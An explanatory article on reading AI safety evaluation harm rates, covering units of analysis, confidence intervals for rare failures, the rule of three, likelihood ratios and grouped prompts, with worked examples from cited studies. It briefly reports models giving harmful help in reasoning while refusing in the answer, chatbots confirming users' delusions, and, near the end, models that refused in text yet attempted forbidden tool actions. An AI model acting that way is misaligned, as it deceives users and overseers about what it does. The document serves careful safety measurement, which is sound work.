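# How to interpret safety evaluation results when harmful outputs are rare

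## What a harm rate measures and what it means across millions of responses

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system produces output that its examiners have decided in advance to count as harmful. To test a chatbot, the examiners write prompts or draw them from real use, and the chatbot answers each one once or several times. A grader then labels every answer harmful or harmless. The grader can be a person, but it is often another language model following written instructions, because human review is slow and expensive. The harm rate is the share of a stated unit (responses, conversations, prompts or users) that contains a harmful output under a stated rule.

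The harm rate is often very small, which makes it easy to misread. Readers can overreact by treating it as a sign of serious danger when the evidence doesn't support that, for instance by withdrawing a useful system over a few minor lapses. They can also underreact by dismissing the rate as practically zero when it represents harm that someone should stop.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, write the definition out. Let x be a prompt from some collection D, let y be the model's answer to it, and let h(x, y) equal 1 if the grader finds substantive help with a harmful request and 0 if not. The harm rate is then the average of h:

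R = E[h(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y drawn from the model's possible answers to x.

R can change with the set of prompts, the grader or the generation settings, even if the model stays the same. It also depends on what counts as an answer. Some models print their reasoning before they reply, and Latif and colleagues grade the reasoning and the reply separately, because a model can give harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer.

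OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) illustrates how much the meaning of a harm rate depends on D. It compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, using language models to grade the answers, and reports the share that did not break OpenAI's content policies. On prompts in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, that share was 0.273 for the August version and 0.926 for the October version, so the harm rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 72.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT gave bad answers in August to people who wrote to it in such a state.

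### Three harmful responses in 10,000

Take an invented assistant that gives 10 million responses a day. Its developer draws a random sample of 10,000 responses. An automated grader flags 13 of them, and human reviewers read those 13 and confirm 3 as harmful. The harm rate per response is

3 / 10,000 = 0.0003 = 0.03%,

or about 1 response in 3,300. Over a whole day the expected count is 0.0003 × 10,000,000 = 3,000 harmful responses, and over a year a little more than a million. (A developer who scaled up the 13 flags without reading them would report 13,000 a day.) Three cases fix the true rate only loosely, so a careful report would attach a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the sample. The grader may also have passed over harmful responses that no human then read. Leave both worries aside for the moment and take 0.03% as correct.

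The developer can say that 99.97% of responses are harmless, and a critic can say that there are 3,000 harmful responses a day. Both are correct, because the critic's figure is the 0.03% harm rate multiplied by the number of responses per day.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of this multiplication, in which a model fails once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day. It would produce one harmful output a day on average. If the failures are independent, about 37% of days would have none and some would have two or three, whereas the invented assistant, at its rate and volume, would produce harmful outputs every day.

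Neither the harm rate nor the count of harmful responses is enough on its own to judge how worrying a system is. The count rises with traffic even if the system stays the same. An assistant with only 100,000 responses a day and a harm rate of 3% also produces 3,000 harmful responses, but each use of it is a hundred times riskier. The rate can also fall while the number of harmful responses rises. Suppose the invented assistant doubles its traffic to 20 million responses a day and its developer cuts the rate by a third, to 0.02%. The count goes up to 4,000 a day. The rate is the figure to use when deciding whether the new version is safer to use, while the count helps in planning how many crisis counsellors or moderators to hire.

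Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the same separation for public records of AI accidents. Recorded incidents can rise because of more harm per use, more use, or more reporting, and the raw total doesn't separate these causes. Their first step is to word the question using a template: among a stated group, in a stated situation, how many stated harmful events occur per stated period? For the running case, that gives "among all responses the assistant gives to its users, how many contain output that the reviewers' rule classes as harmful, per day?" Filling in the template requires choosing a unit and a time span.

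### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the thing counted, and it has to be the same in the numerator and the denominator. Changing it can change the harm rate tenfold even when the assistant's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the 10 million daily responses come from 2 million conversations held by 1 million people. The table gives the rates for two ways the 3,000 harmful responses might be distributed. In the first, each occurs in a different conversation with a different person. In the second, 100 people receive 30 each, spread over three conversations per person.

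| Unit | Total per day | Rate if 3,000 people get one each | Rate if 100 people get 30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Conversations | 2,000,000 | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| Users | 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.01% |

So the rate per user can be ten times the rate per response or a third of it. A developer who has already seen the data could choose the unit that looks best, which is a good reason to require developers to record the unit beforehand.

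Any rate per user depends on the time window. If harmful responses occur at random at a rate of p per response, a person who receives m responses has a 1 − (1 − p)^m chance of seeing at least one. With p = 0.0003 and ten responses a day, that chance is 0.3% in a day but 8.6% in a month of 300 responses, so "0.3% of users" should always be quoted with "per day".

Real failures are not spread randomly across conversations, though. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with five chatbots, all shared publicly by users. One automated grader labelled 1.6% of the chatbots' turns toxic and another labelled 3.2%, so the measured rate depended on the grader. On all five platforms, conversations in which the user was more toxic also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. When harmful responses cluster like this, fewer conversations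 contain one than the formula for independent events would predict.

A harm rate measured per conversation depends partly on how long the conversations are. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers for emotional content over ChatGPT conversations. Their basic method counts a conversation as positive if any message in it triggers the classifier. They point out that this biases the results towards false positives in long conversations, because every extra message is another chance for a mistaken flag. Two products with the same rate per message will have different rates per conversation if people talk longer to one of them.

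A conversation can be harmful even if a grader would find no single response in it harmful. OpenAI, in a post on how ChatGPT recognises context in sensitive conversations, notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. If an evaluation grades each response without showing the grader the rest of the conversation, it may not count such cases.

The harm rate per prompt, meaning the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful answer, depends on how many answers evaluators sample for each prompt. Angell and colleagues gave several small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request with ordinary randomness, 74% of the requests drew at least one. A request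 counted toward the 74% even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the share of all answers that were harmful could be far lower.

### Prompts without an answer

A system sometimes returns no usable answer because the text breaks off or the model never gets from its reasoning to a reply. Evaluators must then decide whether to count that prompt in the denominator of the harm rate. Latif and colleagues faced this choice when they tested VibeThinker-3B, a small open model tuned for reasoning, on 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. The model produced a recorded final answer to only 63.8% of them. Graders judged 140 answers unsafe, which is 18.3% of the answered prompts but 11.7% of all 1,200.

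The lower figure is lower only because it counts about 434 blanks as safe responses, not because the model is safer. Latif and colleagues object that a missing answer is not a refusal. A model that would have given dangerous instructions but failed to complete its answer has shown no restraint, and it might give them under a higher output limit. If every blank had been an unsafe answer, the rate would have been about 48%. That is surely too pessimistic, but it shows how much the missing answers could change the result. It is sensible to report the rate among answered prompts together with the share answered. Every other model in the same audit answered at least 94% of its prompts, so the treatment of blanks hardly affects their rates.

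Refusals are a different matter. A clear refusal is an answer, and a harmless one, so it belongs in the denominator under either method.

### Severity, concentration and comparison

Even when the unit is clearly defined and the denominator is accurate, a figure like "0.03% of responses" is not enough on its own for a reader to decide how to react.

One of these is severity. The three confirmed responses in the running case might be three crude insults, or they might be an insult, a wrong dose for a child's medicine and a message encouraging someone to kill himself. The harm rate is 0.03% either way. If the second mix held across all traffic, a thousand messages encouraging suicide would go out each day, and any sensible developer would count them separately from the insults. How much more they should weigh in a release decision is a separate question, but readers can't give them any extra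 weight if the report gives only a total.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report severity, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions, scoring each separately as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, "mild" covers flattery or letting a small factual error pass, while "severe" covers confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

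Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person went on to believe or do. They also searched for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found such signs involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They treat that figure as a lower bound because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The severity labels warrant caution because the researchers validated their grader by noting that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, and moderate and severe are only one level apart.

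An overall harm rate also doesn't show whether harm is concentrated in particular topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion, of any of the three kinds, in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of the traffic, which pulls the overall average well below the rate for relationship conversations. In the running case, if only 50 of the 10,000 sampled responses dealt with self-harm and all three harmful responses were among those 50, the harm rate for self-harm responses would be 6%.

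Harm can also be concentrated in a few people. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, using classifiers that detect emotional content such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these users almost never triggered most of the classifiers, often in less than 1% of conversations. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. Emotional content is not in itself harm, and these were all heavy users, but the pattern matches the last column of the table above. Harm concentrated this way calls for a different response from harm spread across many users. If 3,000 people each get one bad answer, the fault probably lies in how the assistant handles some common sort of question, but if 100 people get 30 each, something is going wrong between the assistant and those particular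 users, and each of them is much worse off.

The developer cannot distinguish these situations from the sample alone. Even if 100 people received all the harmful responses, the chance that any two of the three sampled ones came from the same person would be only about 3%. The developer would have to look at the rest of the three users' conversations.

Interpreting a harm rate also requires a comparison rate, which is how often the alternative does harm. The obvious alternative is the previous model. A new assistant's rate of 0.03% is an improvement if the previous model's rate was 0.06%, but a threefold increase if it was 0.01%. Users also have alternatives outside AI. Someone who doesn't ask the assistant about a lump or a violent partner may use a search engine, ask a friend, call a helpline or do nothing, and each of these sometimes leads to harm. A fair comparison would use the same questions,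 the same definition of harm and the same grader for every alternative, but such figures are scarce.

Harm rates are easier to compare between chatbots, but the results are still hard to interpret. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) reports on 50 responses from each of five chatbots to queries from victims of technology-facilitated abuse, such as stalking through a phone or an account. The share of responses containing damaging guidance ranged from 12% for HopeChat to 26% for GPT. With only 50 responses per chatbot, the intervals around those figures are wide (5.6% to 23.8% and 15.9% to 39.6%) and overlap. The chatbots also differed in how often they gave actionable responses, with 6% for HopeChat and 68% for GPT. A system that seldom gives people anything to act on has few opportunities to give damaging guidance, so a low harm rate may accompany unhelpful responses. The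 comparison therefore needs a measure of usefulness as well as harm.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The best-known rates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. It estimated the share of weekly active users, and the share of messages, that show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Gizmodo applied the shares to that total and to the company's figure of about 18 billion messages a week. The table follows Gizmodo's arithmetic and extends it to the last row.

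| Sign | Share of weekly users | Implied people | Share of messages | Implied messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

For psychosis or mania, the rate per user is seven times the rate per message. The two shares in the suicide row are not directly comparable, because the share of users covers only explicit indicators, while the share of messages covers explicit or implicit ones. The implied counts are also imprecise. A share rounded to 0.01% could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, or 0.9 to 2.7 million messages. OpenAI adds that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results substantially, and that its estimates may change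 materially.

The numbers became more distorted as other people repeated them. Futurism's *By the Numbers* reported that 2.4 million people had confided suicidal thoughts, which is twice 0.15% of 800 million. Perhaps somebody had added the attachment group to the suicide group, which gives exactly that total, although OpenAI had noted that its categories overlap. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, but that figure covers only psychosis and mania. The same article contrasted OpenAI's phrase "extremely rare" with critics' references to hundreds of thousands of people. The developer and the critic in the running case have the same disagreement, but this one involves real numbers.

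The 0.15% figure, or 1.2 million people a week, is a base rate. It measures how common distress is among all users, before any test or flag is applied, not how many people received a harmful answer or became suicidal because of ChatGPT. Many people are in distress before they open a chatbot. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) cites a government study in which 18.1% of adolescents aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and stresses how hard it is to establish a causal link between being in distress and seeking help from a chatbot. Treating the 1.2 million as victims of ChatGPT is therefore an overreaction, but it would be an underreaction to conclude that the answers don't matter because the distress came from elsewhere, since these are the people for whom a bad answer matters most.

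OpenAI also evaluated the answers themselves. It ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and scored the share of answers that complied with its desired behaviour. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, that share rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o counted 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, though any two of them agreed on what was undesired only 71% to 77% of the time. For real traffic, OpenAI gave only relative changes. The rate of non-compliant answers fell by about 65% in the first two areas and about 80% in the third. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 65% drop could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

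Multiplying the nine million messages a week that show signs of suicidal thinking by the 9% of test answers that fell short gives 810,000 bad answers a week, but this is not a usable estimate. The 9% comes from conversations that OpenAI selected because models tend to fail on them, and most of the nine million messages are not like that. An answer can also fall short of "desired behaviour" by leaving out a helpline number, which is a lapse but far less serious than encouraging a suicide.

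In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed safety policy in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement if it holds outside the company's own tests. But the rate is per response. In a conversation of 50 responses, a 1% failure rate gives a 39% chance of at least one failure if failures are independent, and a smaller chance if they cluster in certain conversations.

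Mengesha and colleagues, stating their assumptions, estimated the yearly number of conversations in which an American seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to estimated users of all the main chatbots, which gave about 4 million such requests for support in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They took the share that went badly from OpenAI's test results, where undesired answers started at 60% and fell to 8% by the end of 2025. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 while the rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

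This example clearly shows how the count of harmful outputs can rise while the rate falls. But the true totals are probably far lower, since the 60% comes from conversations chosen for their difficulty. The researchers' simulation gave only a 58.6% probability to the combination of rising use and falling harm per use, and left nearly a third unclassified. The trend is more reliable than the totals. If chatbots in ordinary use failed a tenth as often as in the tests in both years, the totals would shrink to 240,000 and 400,000, but the count would still have risen by a factor of 1.7.

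## What a sample of a given size can show

The 0.03% harm rate in the running case comes from three harmful responses in a sample of 10,000. Another random 10,000 from the same day might have contained one harmful response, or six, with no change in the assistant. A confidence interval accounts for this chance variation. Different methods of computing one give nearly the same range when failures are common, but when failures are rare, the most familiar method gives a range that is too narrow and too low.

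### The binomial model

Suppose the assistant's true harm rate is p and the developer draws n responses at random. Every draw then has the same chance p of turning up a harmful response, and the outcome of one draw doesn't affect the next. Under these conditions the number of harmful responses in the sample, X, follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p^k is the chance that k particular responses are all harmful, (1 − p)^(n − k) is the chance that all the others are harmless, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k responses are harmful. Over many samples, X averages np.

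If the probability of a harmful response is p = 0.0003, a sample of n = 10,000 responses will contain 3 harmful ones on average, but it will contain exactly 3 only 22% of the time. A developer who drew a new sample every day would find no harmful responses on about one day in twenty and seven or more on about one day in thirty, even if the assistant stayed the same.

The statistical model holds even when some prompts are riskier than others. A question about suicide may be much more likely to draw a harmful answer than a question about spreadsheets, but a response picked at random from the day's traffic still has the day's average chance of being harmful. The model assumes that the draws are random and independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. Real graders make mistakes, and the intervals in this section don't account for them.

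### Three intervals for 3 in 10,000

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. If p̂ is the observed rate k/n, its standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is about √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. In the running case the standard error is 0.017%, so the interval runs from −0.004% to 0.064%, or −390 to 6,400 harmful responses a day.

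The lower end of the interval is impossible because the number of harmful responses can't be negative. The upper end, 0.064%, is too low. If that were the true rate, a sample of 10,000 would still contain three or fewer harmful responses about 12% of the time, and a 95% interval should extend to the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%.

The method fails for two reasons. First, counts of rare events cluster near zero with a long tail above, so a symmetrical curve fits them badly. Second, the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain few failures gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval, and a sample with no failures gives an interval of zero width.

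Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that on 100 questions, normal intervals with a nominal 95% level contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They advise against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same formula for evaluations with a large number of questions. For rare harms, a large number of questions is not enough, because the interval's accuracy depends on the number of failures. In the running case of 10,000 responses, if the true rate is 0.03%, the normal interval will contain it in only about 80% of samples.

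The Wilson interval repairs this by computing the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. It keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated from the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve. When a sample contains three harmful responses, the upper end of the interval is the rate at which 2.5% of samples would contain three or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which 2.5% would contain three or more.

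| Method | Harm rate | Harmful responses per day | Share of samples whose interval contains a true rate of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.004% to 0.064% | −390 to 6,400 | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.010% to 0.088% | 1,000 to 8,800 | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.006% to 0.088% | 620 to 8,800 | 99% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. But they tested the methods on true scores spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the lower end of a Wilson interval can be too high when the true rate is very low. Suppose the assistant's true rate were 0.0017%, or 170 harmful responses a day. About one in six samples of 10,000 would contain at least one harmful response, and the Wilson interval from any such sample lies entirely above the true rate. Wilson's coverage is therefore only 84%, whereas Clopper-Pearson's coverage never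 falls below the stated 95%. The upper end of the interval matters most for a release decision, and the two methods agree on it.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it on the sample. With a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the interval for the running case is 0.011% to 0.088%. This is close to the Wilson interval but has a different meaning. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the Bayesian interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, and readers often mistake that figure for the probability that the true rate lies in the particular interval they are reading.

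Three failures leave the rate very uncertain, whichever method the developer chooses. With the Clopper-Pearson method, the upper limit is 14 times the lower one. The interval's width relative to the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. With about 100 failures, the interval extends roughly 20% on either side of the estimate, and with about 400, it extends roughly 10%. At a rate of 0.03%, a developer would need about 333,000 responses to find 100 failures.

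### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the reviewers had found nothing harmful in the 10,000 responses. The observed rate would be zero, but a rare failure can easily stay out of a sample. The chance that n independent responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three.

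Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this reasoning to doctors in a 1983 JAMA article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no adverse events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero. Kaur (2026) applies the argument to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The table combines some of Kaur's figures with larger samples and the traffic of the running case.

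| Trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the rate | Upper bound per 10 million responses | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | If 0.1% | If 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 57,000 | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% (1 in 701) | 14,000 | almost 0 | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% (1 in 3,340) | 3,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% (1 in 33,400) | 300 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.005% |

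The figure of 520 trials is the size of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The figure of 2,100 is the size of a subset of SafetyBench, the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a perfect score on it would put an upper bound on the rate of wrong answers, not the rate of harmful outputs.

The bound for 10,000 clean responses is 0.03%, the same rate that the developer estimated from three failures. An assistant with that rate would produce a clean sample of this size one time in twenty. So a competitor who reports no failures in 10,000 responses may have a much safer product, or may have one with the same failure rate that produced a clean sample by chance.

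These bounds are one-sided, so the entire 5% chance of error lies above the bound. With no failures, a two-sided 95% interval, matching the one for three failures, has an upper limit of about 3.7/n.

Kaur calls it false certification when an unsafe system passes a test because it happened to produce no failures. The last three columns of the table give the probability of this for three true failure rates. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of producing no failures on 520 prompts. To keep that chance below 5%, a test needs 299 prompts for a true rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

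The rule of three applies to one kind of failure at a time. If a developer tests for 20 kinds of harm and sees none of them, the bound must hold for all 20 together. Colombi and colleagues give the standard correction, ln(M/α)/n, for M kinds of failure, a sample of size n and an error chance of α. With M = 20, α = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.06%, twice the uncorrected figure. They warn against counting only the kinds that failed to appear, because which kinds those are depends on the sample, and the bound then fails more often than it should. They also prove that if the list of possible failures is infinite, the sample size alone cannot give a useful bound.

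### How far one result should move belief

The 59% in the table is the chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% produces a clean result. It is easy to misread as the chance that a system with a clean result has a rate of 0.1%, which also depends on how plausible that rate was before the test. Kaur deals with this by asking how far a result should shift the odds between two rates. The paper is a single-author preprint of July 2026 from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so it is easy to check.

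Take an elevated rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s = r × p_u, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. Multiplying the odds that held before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For a clean result the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n,

and for exactly one failure it is

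Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and Λ₁ is 1.54. If the two rates were thought equally likely beforehand, the probability of the elevated rate falls from 50% to 44% after a clean result, or rises to 61% after one failure. Neither shift is large. The next table converts Kaur's results from bits to odds and adds which rate each result favours.

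| Rates compared | Clean result in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

As harm gets rarer, a clean result approaches no evidence at all, while one failure approaches a factor of two. The two carry equal weight, in opposite directions, where n × p_u × (1 − r) is half of ln(1/r). The elevated rate at that point is

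p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)],

which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.0007% for 100,000. Below this crossing rate a single failure is the stronger evidence, and above it the clean result is.

Kaur concludes from the upper half of the table that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence, in bits, as one observed failure. This is correct but less encouraging than it sounds, because both results favour the safer hypothesis. A system with a 1% rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one suggests a lower rate. Kaur notes that a single failure counts against the system only when the elevated rate is below twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs such a failure only in the narrow band of elevated rates between 0.13% and 0.27%.

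The weight of a single failure also depends heavily on r. Kaur sets r to one half because safety reports commonly claim to have halved a harm rate. But a developer may want to know whether the failure rate is 0.1% or practically zero, say 0.001%. Between those rates, one failure in 520 favours the higher by about 60 to 1, while no failures favours the lower by only 1.7 to 1. The rule that one rare failure is worth at most a factor of two comes from comparing rates that are close together.

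The choice of elevated rate gives a developer even more room to overstate the evidence. The same clean run of 520 provides evidence of almost 14 to 1 against a rate of 1% but almost none against 0.01%. A developer could quote the large figure to readers who are worried about the small rate, so any such claim should state both rates, and preferably the developer should fix them before the test. How strong the evidence must be before release depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, which a later section discusses.

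The calculation works for any number of failures. With k failures, the factor 1/r appears k times and the exponent becomes n − k. In the running example of 3 failures in 10,000, comparing rates of 0.06% and 0.03% gives a ratio of 8 × 0.05 = 0.40. A developer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 28% chance.

### The limits of passive tests

Kaur also argues that for some harms no clean test can reassure anyone. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two when the elevated rate is below 0.0014%. This follows from the formula for Λ₀, given the assumptions. But the cap of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. It may suit a test whose prompts experts have to write, but the invented assistant produces 10 million responses a day. If its developer could afford to grade a million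 of them, the limit would drop to 0.00014%.

The limit also doesn't apply to testers who adapt their attacks as they go. Kaur rewrites the formula using the chances that a testing procedure draws out harm from an unsafe system and from an acceptable one. Suppose an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 9 to 1 in favour of safety. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that if unsafe systems gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. If the expert also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, a failed campaign gives only 1.5 to 1, so a high success rate against unsafe systems doesn't by itself make a procedure informative.

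Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations and did not measure them. To estimate the 90%, a laboratory has to run the campaign on a model it already knows is unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The other percentage is harder still to estimate, because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. The whole campaign also counts as only one trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, counting them as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

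### Responses that come in groups

Fixed lists of prompts can also inflate the number of trials. Evaluators often write one template and reword it to make ten variants. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the other nine, so the ten answers provide less information than answers to ten unrelated prompts would.

The design effect measures the loss. Suppose the prompts come in groups of m, the outcome for each prompt has variance σ², and any two outcomes in a group have correlation ρ. The total for a group then has variance

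mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. The design effect rises from 1 when ρ is 0, which leaves the effective sample size at n, to m when ρ is 1, which makes each group count as a single trial.

Even a weak correlation within groups can substantially reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. If the 520 clean prompts came from 52 templates with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size would be 274 and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If the model always responded the same way to all variants of a template, the effective sample size would be only 52 and the upper bound would be 5.6%.

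These adjusted bounds are approximate, because the binomial formula applies to a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size only corrects a variance. Kaur recommends reporting both the Clopper-Pearson interval for the raw counts and an interval from a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate.

Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without grouping the questions. Grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which sets the same mathematics questions in many languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. Squaring the DROP ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so ignoring the groups overstates the effective sample size about ninefold. All three tests measure ability. Harmful answers may cluster more or less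 strongly, so evaluators would have to measure ρ on their own data.

Correcting the standard error for grouping is also not enough when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with grouped questions and found that, on small tests, even the corrected normal confidence interval excluded the true score too often.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the running case, because the developer drew 10,000 single responses at random from 10 million. If each conversation has five responses, fewer than about 20 pairs in a typical sample will come from the same conversation. The interval therefore remains valid even if harm is heavily concentrated in certain conversations. If the developer had drawn 2,000 whole conversations and graded all five responses in each, a correlation of 0.2 between responses in the same conversation would cut the effective sample size from 10,000 to about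 5,600.

### Several answers to the same prompt

Sampling a model several times on each prompt creates groups too. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = [Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

Here n is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers to each, Var(x) is the variation between prompts and E(σ²) is the average variation among answers to one prompt. Raising K shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from E(σ²). In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly, a second answer to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, and adding more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in total. An evaluator who collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts learns a lot about those prompts, but much less about other prompts than one who collects a single answer to each of 10,000 prompts.

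*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for computing such intervals, attributes the threefold increase in standard errors to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller's largest ratio came from different questions about a shared passage. Miller also objects to treating repeated answers as independent, so the warning still applies to them, though the size of the effect may differ.

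In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models software tools and measured how often the models attempted forbidden actions, including cases where a model refused in its text but acted anyway. They report Clopper-Pearson intervals, which is good practice, but they ran every configuration three times and pooled the runs when comparing conditions. For one model under one set of instructions and one monitoring mode, this gives 252 results from 84 prompts. If repeated runs of a prompt correlate at 0.8, which is a guess, those 252 results are about as informative as 97 independent ones.

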